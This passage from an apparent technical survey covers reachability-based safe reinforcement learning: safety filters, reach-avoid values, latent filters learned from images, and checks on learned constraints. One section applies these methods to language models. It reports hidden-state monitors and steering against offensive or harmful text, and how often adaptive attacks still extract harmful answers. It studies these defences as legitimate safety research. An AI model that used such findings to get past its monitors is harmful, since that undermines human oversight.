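with l = M inside the goal, l negative outside it, and g equal to M in safe states and −M in the failure set. Wherever V is positive, V/M is the lower bound on the success probability described earlier, which they call a reach-avoid probability certificate. Training uses the version corrected for discounting, which is no longer guaranteed.

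At each iteration, the algorithm tries to raise the chance of success in every state, and it also lowers the cost in states where the corrected estimate is at least p. In those states, the updates for the two objectives can move the policy's parameters in opposing directions. When they do, the algorithm removes from each update the part that works against the other. For example, if one update is (1, 0) and the other is (−1, 1), the corrected updates are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). Their sum, (0.5, 1.5), makes progress on both objectives.

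After the same number of training iterations, the new method reached the goal in 78% of runs on a navigation task, compared with 62% for RC-PPO. On an aircraft task, it succeeded in 89% of runs, compared with 74% for RC-PPO. It also had lower costs and higher success rates than the other methods on two simulated robots with 10% noise in their actions.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence for graded margins than the 2021 particle experiment did. Pan and colleagues compared their value with one that gives a signal only at the goal, using the same correction for discounting in both:

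| Success rate | Signal only at the goal | Graded target margin |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 44% | 80% |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 32% | 94% |
| Point robot | 45% | 78% |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 47% | 88% |

The results changed less smoothly with p than its definition suggests. With p = 0, the hopping robot barely moved, which kept the cost low but was useless. Any setting from 0.1 to 0.7 gave a high success rate at moderate cost. From 0.8 upwards, the cost rose sharply for little extra success. In practice, p acted more like a training weight than a direct control on the actual probability of success. The convergence proof covers local solutions of the corrected problem, not the original one.

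### Diffusion policies: keeping several safe options

Most of these algorithms use a Gaussian policy, which outputs an average action and a spread around it. This works well when the good actions form a single cluster. If a drone can pass an obstacle on the left or right, however, averaging the two actions would send it straight into the obstacle. A Gaussian policy can learn to pass on one side, but that side may be the worse one.

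A diffusion policy starts with random noise and turns it into an action through a series of small corrections, so it can represent several separate clusters. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, published in September, combined such a policy with a reachability critic, a network that estimates Q_A. With signs converted, the probability of an action is proportional to

- exp(α Q_r(s, a)) in a safe state, if Q_A(s, a) ≥ 0, and zero for any other action
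- exp(β Q_A(s, a)) in a doomed state

Here Q_r is the task value, and larger values of α and β concentrate the policy on its best actions. Suppose left, right and straight have task values of 5, 5 and 8 and safety values of 0.3, 0.3 and −0.5. The target gives left and right a probability of one half each and straight a probability of zero, even though straight has the highest task value. In a doomed state where the safety values are −0.2, −0.4 and −1, the target with β = 5 gives left a probability of about 72%, right 27% and straight 1%.

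The algorithm trains the policy using the gradient of the log of this target with respect to the action, which is α∇Q_r in safe states and β∇Q_A in doomed ones. The network learns to correct noisy actions in this direction, so training doesn't have to pass gradients through the whole chain of corrections.

The critic is also used to classify states as safe or unsafe, which depends on the best action available in each state. The algorithm approximates that action by evaluating one action sampled from the policy and several random variations of it. If the best action is not among these candidates, the critic rates the state as less safe than it would after a complete search. In a drone task, raising the number of candidates from 8 to 32 eliminated the observed violations but made the drone less accurate. Drawing the candidates independently from the policy worked worse because they clustered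 around its usual actions.

Li and colleagues prove that if the critic's error never exceeds ε_Q, raising both safety thresholds from 0 to ε_Q prevents the critic from treating an unsafe state or action as safe. They kept both thresholds at 0 in their experiments, and they don't have a method for establishing ε_Q.

They also reran the earlier reachability methods on two simulated robots with speed limits. The cost is the average number of steps above the limit per run:

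| Method | Swimmer reward | Swimmer cost | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability-constrained RL (2022) | 75 | 14.5 | 5,014 | 391.7 |
| RESPO (2023) | 37 | 8.4 | 2,323 | 8.4 |
| Safe Score Matching (2026) | 45 | 0.5 | 2,754 | 0.0 |

The 2022 method earned a high reward on HalfCheetah, but two of its five training runs broke the limit at almost every step. RESPO used ten times as much simulated experience as the other two methods. The newer method was clearly safer than both, and it earned more reward than RESPO.

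On a drone task whose reference path repeatedly approached the boundary, the method tracked the path most accurately but classified the fewest states as safe. RESPO classified more states as safe and was more often correct when it did. All the tests were simulations. The theory assumes deterministic dynamics, so the method would need a different safety value if outcomes were random.

### A task value with a safety cap

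In October 2026, Rao and colleagues merged the two objectives at the level of the value function instead of the policy. Leaving out disturbances, their joint value is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{ r(s, a), K g(s) } + γ min{ r(s, a) + E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)], Q_A^π(s, a) }

Here K is a positive scale for the margin, and Q_A^π is the discounted safety value of the joint policy, computed from K g. If the reward terms are smaller in both minima, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation, r + γE[max Q]. Otherwise, the safety terms cap the value, so future reward cannot compensate for an expected failure.

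The scale K sets how soon the cap takes effect. In this illustration, the joint value is the smaller of the task value and K times the avoid value, which is a good approximation when γ is close to 1:

| Action | Task value | Avoid value | Joint value, K = 10 | Joint value, K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut through the obstacle | 60 | −0.2 | −2 | −200 |
| Pass close to it | 40 | 0.3 | 3 | 40 |
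| Make a wide detour | 30 | 5 | 30 | 30 |

The agent rejects the unsafe action with both K = 10 and K = 1,000. With K = 10, it makes the detour, although passing close is safe and earns more reward, while with K = 1,000 it passes close.

The joint value determines the policy, the policy determines the safety value, and the safety value caps the joint value. A tiny change in the joint value can change which action is best and make the safety value jump, so repeated updates of the whole system may not converge. Rao and colleagues therefore update the safety value faster than the joint value, which keeps it close to the true safety of the current policy. In the theory, the ratio of the joint value's learning rate to the safety value's goes to zero. Their neural-network version, JointSAC, trains the joint critic at half the safety critic's learning rate.

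**Conditions for the guarantee.** In the theory, the final policy never leaves the safe set and earns the highest return of any policy that stays there. The theorem needs finitely many states and actions, and K must be at least

(2 − γ) r_max / ( (1 − γ) δ )

where r_max is the largest reward per step and δ is the smallest avoid value, before scaling, that the safe policies under consideration maintain. With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and δ = 0.05, K must be at least 2,020. If the best policies run right along the edge of the safe set, δ is zero and no finite K is enough, although the loss can shrink as K grows.

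Two further conditions are harder to meet. First, training must settle near a joint value whose policy is already safe throughout the safe set. The theorem shows that such a solution stays safe and improves, but not that training from a random start will reach it. Second, the safety value must be negative for every action that could leave the safe set. The discounted avoid value can violate this condition because it may be positive even when a crash is certain. Raising K doesn't help because it scales the value without changing its sign.

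**Comparison with filters.** Rao and colleagues solved one small problem exactly, without neural networks. A point with limited acceleration had to stay between −1 and 1, while its reward was highest at 1.2. No method violated the constraint, but they lost different amounts of return compared with the best safe policy:

| Method | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Least-restrictive filter | 0.452 |
| Safe action closest to the proposed one | 0.301 |
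| Safe action with the highest unconstrained task value | 0.301 |
| Joint value, K = 20,000 | 0 |
| Joint value, K = 10,000 | 0.541 |
| Joint value, K = 1,000 | 5.615 |

The joint value beat the filters only with a very large K. With K half as large, it did worse than all three filters, so the advantage of planning around the constraint depends on choosing K well.

The larger tests covered eleven simulated robot tasks in which an opponent pushed on the robot's body. Each method had five training runs and 1,500 test runs per task. JointSAC's average cost was at most 0.03, and it earned more reward than the least-restrictive filter on ten tasks. On the standard hopping task, JointSAC earned 3,267 and the filter earned 1,170. The two were closer on safety, with JointSAC having a lower cost on four tasks, the filter on two, and both at zero on the other five. JointSAC's safety advantage was more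 consistent against methods that limit an expected total, although some of those earned more reward on particular tasks.

For each task, Rao and colleagues used the largest K that trained without violations or instability. These values ranged from 200 to 1,200. In a separate test, a larger K generally increased the reward but eventually destabilised training on one walking robot. The expected reduction in jitter is plausible because the policy learns to avoid the boundary in advance, but the results don't demonstrate it because the evaluation measured reward and violations, not smoothness.

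### Choosing a route

A filter works well when engineers expect to replace the task policy, because the same safety value applies to any task with the same dynamics and constraint. Training under the constraint works well when the task is fixed and good behaviour depends on planning ahead. For tasks defined by goals instead of accumulated reward, DOHJ-PPO builds the avoid value into the target.

Engineers can also train a policy under the constraint and use the filter. A policy that satisfies the constraint triggers the filter less often, and the filter still corrects some of its mistakes. Choi and colleagues' drones finished sooner when the policy had also trained with the filter. But if the policy and the filter use the same safety network, an error in that network affects both.

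| Route | Guarantee claimed | Main assumptions | What the engineer must tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time filter | The system stays in the safe set | Exact safety value and a safe start | Threshold ε |
| Reachability-constrained RL | Training converges to a locally optimal policy that meets the constraint | Finite deterministic system, three separate learning speeds | Multiplier cap, learning rates |
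| RESPO | Training converges to a local optimum, and the optimal policy re-enters the safe set where possible | Finite system, four learning speeds; deterministic dynamics and γ near 1 for re-entry | Learning rates, discount factors |
| RC-PPO | Training converges to a locally optimal policy for the cheapest safe route | Deterministic dynamics | Range of budgets, discount factor |
| Probability certificates | The uncorrected value is a lower bound on the chance of success | Exact value; the correction used in training removes the guarantee | Required probability p, discount factor |
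| Safe Score Matching | The target distribution is optimal for fixed critics; no guarantee for the trained policy | Deterministic dynamics, accurate critics | α, β, candidate actions, safety thresholds |
| Joint Bellman operator | The final policy is safe and earns the best return among safe policies | Finite system, large K, negative safety values for unsafe actions, training that settles near a safe solution | K, ratio of learning speeds |

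## Margins learned from data: camera images and language models

All the training methods described so far need a value of g in every state the agent visits. Nobody has a formula for how close an open bag of sweets is to spilling, or how close a half-written sentence is to becoming abusive. But people can usually recognise such failures, and a classifier trained on their judgements can supply the margin.

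### From labelled images to an avoid value

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, computed an avoid value directly from camera images. Their latent safety filter takes four steps:

1. Record the robot in action, including some failures, and label each image as safe or failed.
2. Train a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of actions. Its encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers z, the latent state, and its transition model predicts the next latent state from z and the action.
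3. Train a classifier g(z) on the labels.
4. Train the avoid value on runs simulated inside the world model, with g(z) as the margin.

The classifier's loss is max(0, δ − g(z)) for a safe image and max(0, δ + g(z)) for a failed one, where g(z) is the image's score and δ is a positive constant. With δ = 1, a safe image that scores 0.3 has a loss of 0.7, and one that scores 1 or more has no loss. Training with this loss puts the scores on the correct side of zero but doesn't make them proportional to the distance from failure, which is one reason learned margins are often nearly binary.

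The last step uses Fisac and colleagues' discounted update with z in place of s. If the world model's predictions are random, the update averages over them, which can hide a small chance of failure. Nakamura and colleagues mention taking the worst of several predictions as a more cautious option.

The first test of the method used a simulated driving problem with a known exact solution. The value learned from images classified 97.6% of states correctly, compared with 98.0% for a value learned from the car's true position and heading. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter rejected states from which only a right turn would have avoided the obstacle.

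In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a distance could not express the rule. In one recorded failure, the classifier detected the problem at step 28, when the blocks had fallen. The avoid value turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. The table shows the results of 50 runs per controller:

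| Controller | Lifted the block safely | Knocked a block over | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With a filter on estimated risk, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| With a filter on estimated risk, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With the latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

To test the filter on a real robot lifting a bag of Skittles, the researchers recorded 1,000 random motions, 150 safe lifts and 150 spills, and labelled the images by hand. A policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single sweet. The filter did not hinder a more careful policy, which dropped one sweet in 15 runs with or without it. The researchers set the filter's threshold to 0.3 on the real robot and 0.4 in the block simulation, instead of the theoretical value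 of zero.

### When the world model is wrong

The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills with two kinds of M&Ms, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the bags as similar, but the transition model could not predict how the M&Ms bags would move.

Errors in the classifier and in the world model affect the avoid value differently. If the learned margin is always within ε of the true one, the undiscounted value is also within ε of its true value, and raising the filter's threshold to ε covers the error. The world model's errors, however, can grow over successive predictions. If each predicted step adds an error e and the dynamics increase existing errors by 5% per step, the total can reach about 48e after 25 steps. In situations unlike the training data, the engineer has no reliable estimate of either ε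 or e.

A latent filter may confidently rate such unfamiliar situations as safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses this by adding the world model's uncertainty to the state, so that the avoid value also steers the robot away from states where predictions are unreliable. The paper chooses the uncertainty limit by conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets thresholds using held-out data.

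*When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts the filter while the robot is running. The method compares each predicted latent state with the one computed from the next observation, and uses the errors to build a set of plausible latent states. The filter then uses the lowest safety value among these states, so poor predictions make it more cautious.

A filter built around one classifier also enforces only one rule. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user supply, at run time, an image of an outcome to avoid. The filter treats latent states as failures if their similarity to the image exceeds a calibrated threshold.

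### One filter for several robots

In September 2026, Tabbara and colleagues tested whether one latent filter, CrossSafe, could protect different two-armed robots. CrossSafe learns its state representation from images, but its margin is a hand-written signed distance between an obstacle and the robot or anything the robot is holding. The simulator can calculate this distance.

A pretrained encoder represents the scene and each moving link of the arms. The researchers add information such as each link's velocity and its position along the arm, and let the network use the distance and direction from the link to each part of the scene. The safety network scores every link and combines the scores with a soft minimum. It applies the same weights to every link, so it can handle robots with different numbers of joints.

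With κ = 2.5, the soft minimum of 14 equal link scores is 1.06 lower than each score. With 16 links, it is 1.11 lower. Training can compensate for the 1.06 gap, but a filter trained on 14-link robots may be up to 0.05 too cautious on a robot with 16 links.

The tests used five simulated robots and five tasks, with a planner that ignored an obstacle in its path. Tabbara and colleagues trained five filters, leaving out a different robot each time:

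| | No filter | Robots used in training | Robot left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a collision | 64.1% | 39.8% | 49.8% |
| Runs that completed the task | 32.2% | 23.7% | 29.4% |

The hardest transfer was to the Franka-Panda, which has seven joints per arm while the others have six. The full filter reduced collisions from 66.0% to 60.4%, whereas all three simplified versions increased them. On the Piper, another left-out robot, the full filter raised collisions from 51.6% to 56.0%.

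The discount factor of 0.9 may explain some of the remaining collisions. In the earlier chain with margins of 1 and −1, this factor gave a positive value to a state seven steps before an unavoidable crash. At this filter's 25 steps per second, seven steps take only 0.28 s.

### What takes the place of the robot

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes several layers of numbers, and the numbers at one layer are called a hidden state. Researchers have applied the same ideas to these models in two ways. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) guards against the harmful consequences of what a model writes. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) and *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) guard against harmful text itself.

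| | Pandya and colleagues | Karnik and Bansal | Tran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The outside world, which the model knows through text | Hidden state at the latest token | Hidden state at the latest token |
| Action | A message, such as "steer left" | A small change to the hidden state | A change to the hidden state |
| Margin | Distance to an obstacle, or money left in a budget | 0.5 minus the estimated probability that the text so far is offensive | Output of a classifier trained on hidden states |
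| Failure set | Collisions or overspending | Text that the classifier rates as offensive | Hidden states that the classifier rates as harmful |
| Dynamics | A simulator | Recorded outputs of the model | An assumed one-step formula |

### Judging consequences instead of wording

Pandya and colleagues argue that safety depends on what happens after the model acts, and that refusing to act can be dangerous. For example, a model that refuses to steer a moving car may cause a crash. They therefore trained a small language model, ReGuard, to estimate the avoid value from text descriptions and to propose a safe replacement for a dangerous action.

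In a driving simulation, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77% of runs, compared with 85% for a guardrail with access to the car's true position and 40% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no training on the task. But ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover, approving 44% of the actions that led to failures its own recovery policy could not prevent.

The same experiments show the value of looking ahead. A monitor that checked only whether the next action would cause a collision did not substantially improve the success rate, even when the researchers paired it with a recovery policy that had achieved 82% when driving alone. The monitor often intervened too late for the policy to recover.

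In a shopping task, the agent could remove up to five items to bring a cart under $50. The margin was the budget minus the cart total. In Pandya and colleagues' example, the cart starts over budget, so the worst margin over the run is negative whatever the agent does, and success depends on the margin at checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, and so did GPT-4o without extra training. The untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded with five.

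ReGuard also advised a simulated human driver, raising the share of safe arrivals from 45% to 64%. However, the researchers included the correct steering action in ReGuard's prompt, so this tested persuasion more than judgement. They acknowledge that the method needs a simulator with reliable safety outcomes, which many tasks for language models lack.

### Forecasting offensive text

Karnik and Bansal use an existing classifier of offensive language. Their margin is zero at a threshold the designer chooses, whereas a car's margin is zero at physical contact. Suppose a sentence quotes an insult and then condemns it, and the classifier's probabilities as the sentence grows are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the margins are 0.4, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2. The worst margin is negative, so a perfect forecast would flag the sentence. With a threshold of 0.7, the same sentence would pass.

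Karnik and Bansal train the value on recorded responses in which the model always chose its most likely next token, so a negative value predicts offensive text if nobody intervenes. They call this outcome inevitable, but a negative value does not show that every correction would fail, because they compute the value without maximizing over possible corrections.

On the model Llama2-7b, the monitor caught 98% of offensive responses and passed 75% of the others. On one test set, about 14% of the model's responses were offensive. At that rate, about three in five alarms would be false.

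When the value falls below a threshold, the method tries small random changes to the hidden state and keeps the one with the highest value. This produced inoffensive responses to 54% to 85% of the prompts that would otherwise have led to offensive text, depending on the model. The responses were often less relevant to the prompt, and one was a request to imagine being a snowstorm. Karnik and Bansal scored the results with the same classifier that defined the margin, so these figures do not reflect any harm it missed. They tested only offensive language, but say that the method can use other classifiers.

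### Barriers on hidden states

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the safe region as a polytope, a shape with flat sides, in a space of features the model has learned. Each side is a linear limit and all the limits must hold, so the combined margin is the minimum of the linear margins. In a later test, reported in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), the learned boundaries converged to just two planes.

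Tran and colleagues replace the flat sides with neural networks and use them as control barrier functions. Each training label applies to a whole response, so the harmless opening words of a harmful answer also count as harmful. When a barrier turns negative, the program makes the smallest change to the hidden state that satisfies the barrier condition. Suppose the hidden state is a single number equal to the barrier's value, and it has just moved from 0.5 to −1. With a steering strength α of 0.01, the condition requires a step of at least +0.01 from the previous state, so the program replaces −1 with 0.51. With α = 1, it replaces −1 with 1.5.

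This calculation assumes that the hidden state moves exactly as the correction specifies. The actual model computes its next hidden state from the whole text, and the theorem covers only the assumed local motion.

The main tests measured how often attackers obtained harmful answers. Adaptive attacks optimise their prompts against the defended model:

| Model | Standard attacks, before and after | Adaptive attacks, before and after |
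|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% |

Tran and colleagues give α = 0.01 for this comparison, but the figures for every model except Qwen match their separate results for α = 0.1. At 0.01, adaptive attacks on Ministral still succeeded 61% of the time. General knowledge scores stayed close to the originals, but Qwen's score on a mathematics test fell from 24.9% to 13.0%.

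They say that the method gives no worst-case guarantee. Such a guarantee would need a classifier that is right about every possible text, and later layers can still turn an apparently safe hidden state into harmful words. They add that a single correction may not bring the hidden state into the safe region.

A barrier also lets the text come arbitrarily close to the boundary. In October 2026, Singh, Singh and colleagues proposed a filter that keeps a fixed margin from a toxicity threshold (*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*). Their proof uses a continuous-time model of the language model's internal dynamics and assumes certain conditions on the classifier and the available corrections. They tested the filter in simulations on a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

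### Fourteen kinds of harm in one soft minimum

Tran and colleagues also trained separate barriers for 14 categories, including cyberattacks, private information and violence, and merged them with a soft minimum. Without steering, 22.8% of responses from Qwen2-1.5B were harmful. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average, and the merged barrier did better still, but only at low sharpness:

| κ | Harmful responses | Largest gap below the true minimum, (ln 14)/κ |
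|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.86% | 264 |
| 0.03 | 0.71% | 88 |
| 0.1 | 0.89% | 26 |
| 1 | 4.26% | 2.6 |
| 5 | 9.02% | 0.5 |
| 50 | 7.59% | 0.05 |

The least accurate approximations of the minimum gave the best results. Tran and colleagues attribute this to a low κ taking more categories into account. The large approximation error may be another cause. At κ = 0.01, the merged barrier is far below zero for any text unless the individual outputs are in the hundreds. Once any category triggers steering, the barrier condition requires a very large correction, so κ acts as a second control on steering strength.

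Another of their tests supports this reading. On Gemma-2-9B with four barriers, lowering κ from 100 to 1 left the success rate of standard attacks at zero but cut the general-knowledge score from 71% to 44%. For the 14 categories, they report only the rate of harmful responses, so the effect on useful answers is unknown.

The 14 scores may not share a common scale, because Tran and colleagues train each network separately and describe no step that makes the outputs comparable. The training loss requires only that safe examples score at least zero and harmful ones at most −ε, so a network whose outputs are ten times larger can satisfy it equally well. If a sharp minimum combines the scores, that network could dominate the others even if its category is no more serious. Rescaling the scores would reduce this problem, as it does for margins in different units.

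Separate constraints avoid sensitivity to each barrier's scale, because multiplying a barrier by ten multiplies every term in its condition by ten and leaves the permitted corrections unchanged. In the 14-category test, separate constraints gave a harmful rate of 1.8%. In a test with four barriers, they took about 34 ms per corrected token, compared with 2.4 ms for the soft minimum.

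## Checking the learned constraint and finding its faults

The guarantees for avoid and reach-avoid values apply to the exact solutions of their equations. A neural network only approximates those solutions, so an engineer has to check that its output has the correct sign before relying on it.

### Why the theorems do not cover a network

Hsu and colleagues prove that reach-avoid Q-learning converges when a table stores a separate value for each state and action. They note that the neural-network version lacks this guarantee.

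A low training loss doesn't replace checking the learned values, because the loss only compares each estimate with one Bellman update of the network's own estimates. If the two differ by at most ε at every state, the value can still be wrong by as much as ε/(1 − γ), which is 1 for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. In the chain of states with a margin of 1 until an unavoidable crash and −1 afterwards, the exact discounted value fifty steps before the crash is −0.21. A network whose estimate exceeds its Bellman update by 0.01 at every step before the crash gives +0.18 there, which wrongly marks the state as safe.

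The loss is also an average. If one state in 10,000 has an error of 1 and the rest have none, the mean squared error is only 0.0001. Li and colleagues say in their 2024 work on drone racing that their learning algorithm often settles on a poor solution with a loss close to zero, and they don't treat the learned set as reliable.

### False successes and false failures

The most direct check is a rollout. The engineer runs the learned policy in a simulator from some state, scores the run with the exact margins, and compares the sign of the score with the sign of the network's value at that state. If the value is positive but the run fails, the state is a false success, and if the value is negative but the run succeeds, it is a false failure.

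Suppose a check of 1,000 states gives these counts:

| | Run succeeds | Run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Positive value | 570 | 30 |
| Negative value | 130 | 270 |

The 30 false successes are 3% of all states, 10% of the states from which the policy fails, and 5% of the states that the network accepts. The 5% figure matters most to a user who starts the system only in accepted states. Published rates are hard to compare without the denominator, which Hsu and colleagues do not state.

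Their 2021 results are still a useful benchmark:

| Task | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with tight turns | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car with wide turns | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar Lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Two-car pursuit game | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

The single cars drive at constant speed and must reach an inner circle without leaving an outer one. The figures for the pursuit game come from 11.4 million starting states. The false-success rate was the higher of the two error rates in every task, although the exact discounted value, paired with its own best policy, would produce no false successes.

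Engineers can also choose which states to simulate. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) measures error by the same mismatch of signs and picks new states to simulate as it corrects the learned set.

### Simulating before acting

Hsu and colleagues' remedy is to treat the learned policy as an untrusted oracle, a source of suggestions that may be wrong. Starting from a state where a simulated run of the learned policy succeeds, the program repeats these steps:

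1. Simulate the action that the task policy proposes.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the learned reach-avoid policy.
3. If this run reaches the goal without failing, carry out the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, follow the reach-avoid policy, which the previous check has already shown to succeed.

This scheme is a form of shielding. It predicts the outcome by simulating the policy that would take over, rather than using the network's value as evidence of safety. With deterministic dynamics and an exact simulator, the prediction always matches what happens, so the false-success rate on both cars falls to zero by construction. False-failure rates of 4.8% and 2.5% remained, presumably because the learned policy fails from some states where the best policy would succeed.

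The point where the learned constraint crosses zero depends on the simulator. Suppose a car is 9.5 m from a wall, moving at 6 m/s, and its simulated brakes slow it at 2 m/s². The simulated car stops after 9 m, so the check passes. If a wet road reduces the real braking to 1.8 m/s², the car needs 10 m and hits the wall. An engineer who knows that braking can be this weak could simulate the weaker brakes or require at least 1 m to spare.

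A rollout also tests a policy only against the opponent in the simulation. In the pursuit game, Hsu and colleagues took 500 starting states from which the attacking car had beaten the learned defender. They then searched up to 59,049 sequences of defensive moves in each of two rounds. For 33% of those states, at least one sequence beat the attacker. For states where the attacker had lost, the search changed only 1.2% of the results.

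### Certifying a region instead of a single state

A robot never knows its state exactly, so a successful rollout from the estimated state isn't enough. Li and colleagues certify a small ball of states at once. They simulate one run without disturbances and bound how far any other run from the ball can drift from it when the system applies the same controls. After t steps, the drift is at most

Δ_t = L_s^t ε_s + L_w ε_w (1 + L_s + … + L_s^(t−1))

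Here ε_s is the radius of the ball, ε_w is the largest disturbance, and L_s and L_w limit how much one step can amplify differences in state and disturbance. The method reduces the safety and target margins by Δ_t times their respective Lipschitz constants. If the run still succeeds with the reduced margins, every state in the ball can reach the goal safely under every allowed disturbance.

The bound loosens quickly. With L_s = 1.05, ε_s = 0.05 and L_w ε_w = 0.01, the drift allowance is 0.32 after 15 steps and 0.88 after 30. Li and colleagues therefore offer a slower, often tighter test that solves a series of convex optimisation problems. Their policy won 89% of drone races from states in the learned set, and every simulated race from states certified by the tighter test. In flights with real drones, it also won from all 50 starting states, not counting crashes that the researchers traced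 to weak batteries or tracking failures. Both tests can run ten times a second, but the guarantee holds only if the dynamics and the disturbance bound are correct.

### Statistical bounds

Sampling can replace the worst-case constants. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, simulate pairs of nearby starting states and use the largest drift they observe. The number of pairs they need is about

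N = (2/ε) ( ln(1/β) + 1 )

where ε is the accepted risk and 1 − β the confidence. They use 158 pairs, which gives a risk of at most 10% with 99.9% confidence. Reducing the risk to 1% would take about 1,580.

The risk applies to states drawn the same way as the sample. Smith and colleagues note that it does not apply to the states the drone visits in flight, which its controller selects. Their complete procedure, which also searches for extra safe states near the edge of the certified region, beat the competing controllers in simulations from 500 starting states. But it took 126 ms per control step on average, which is too slow for a drone that needs a new command every 100 ms.

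Conformal prediction instead corrects the network's value. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) compare the learned avoid value with the discounted value that the learned safety policy achieves in simulation. For each calibration state, they record how much the network overestimates the achieved value, counting underestimates as zero. They then choose a correction q that at most a share α of these errors exceed. With 99 states and α = 0.06, q is the 94th smallest error. The filter accepts an action only if the next state's learned value is above q.

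They tested this on a simulated highway with two other vehicles, using 10,000 calibration states and a task controller that ignored the traffic. They trained five networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and ran each filter 50 times with α = 0.06:

| Filter | Correction q | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46% |
| Best single network | 0.87 | 2% |
| Worst single network | 2.37 | 22% |
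| All five networks | one for each network | 4% |

The network with the largest correction had the most violations. Tabbara and colleagues explain that a large correction makes the filter intervene early, in states where the safety policy has had little training. The five-network filter accepts an action if any one network does, and otherwise follows the policy of the network with the highest corrected value. It performed nearly as well as the best network, without anyone having to know in advance which network was best.

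The correction doesn't remove the optimism of the discounted avoid value, because the simulated reference value has the same discount. Tabbara and colleagues therefore add a second check, in which they run the finished system and count the failures. After k failures in N independent runs, a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution describes the probability of a safe run. For 2 failures in 50 runs, the distribution has a mean of 94%, and the probability of a safe run is above 88% with 95% confidence. The difference between 2% and 4% in the table comes from a single run.

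Failure counts are easier to interpret because the runs include the filter's effect on which states the system visits. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) similarly raises the threshold of a learned value until it can bound the probability that an accepted state is unsafe. These results are all probabilistic. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) adds that a set containing most future outcomes may not be close to the full set of reachable states, so a rare outcome may lie far outside it.

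### From symptom to cause

A failure rate doesn't identify what is wrong, so before testing any explanation, the engineer should replay a failing run from the same starting state and log each margin separately, along with the network's value and every intervention by the filter.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never moves | The objective contains only avoidance, or the filter rejects every action | Switch off the filter in simulation |
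| It reaches the goal and then crashes | The value ignores everything after arrival | Run the safest policy from the state of arrival |
| It hovers short of the goal | Going now and going later have almost equal values | Compare the gap between their Q values with the network's error |
| It is safe for each requirement but not for all | The requirements need conflicting actions | Run each requirement's own safety policy and log all the margins |
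| The safe set shrinks with every new constraint | The soft minimum becomes more cautious | Score simulated runs from rejected states with the exact minimum |
| It fails only under noise | An average hides the bad outcomes | Repeat the run many times with and without noise |

**The agent never moves.** If the agent starts moving once the filter is off, the next step is to measure the filter's false failures. In an extreme case, *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* trained a safety value for a hopping robot with failures as the only fixed reference and no discount. Nothing in the training data raised the values, so the network rated every test state as unsafe, although 23.6% were safe. A filter using this network would reject every action. If the agent stays still without a filter, the objective is the more likely cause. Pan and colleagues warn that an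 agent minimising cost may stay near its starting point when only arrival at the goal gives a learning signal.

**The agent reaches the goal and then crashes.** If the safest policy can avoid a crash from the state where the agent arrives, the agent only needs a different controller from then on. Smith and colleagues switch the drone to a planner once it is inside the target. If the safest policy crashes too, the crash was already unavoidable when the agent arrived, and the engineer should train on the reach-always-avoid value that Sharpless and colleagues introduced.

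**The agent hovers short of the goal.** Without a discount, an agent can postpone reaching the goal forever without losing value. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when a safe arrival after N steps has a value of γᴺ, the best policy takes the fewest steps. Waiting one step then lowers the value by γᴺ(1 − γ). At 10 steps from the goal, this loss is 0.009 for γ = 0.99 and 0.035 for γ = 0.9. At 100 steps, it is 0.004 for γ = 0.99 but almost zero for γ = 0.9. The loss is largest when γ = N/(N + 1), so the best γ depends on how far from the goal the agent gets stuck.

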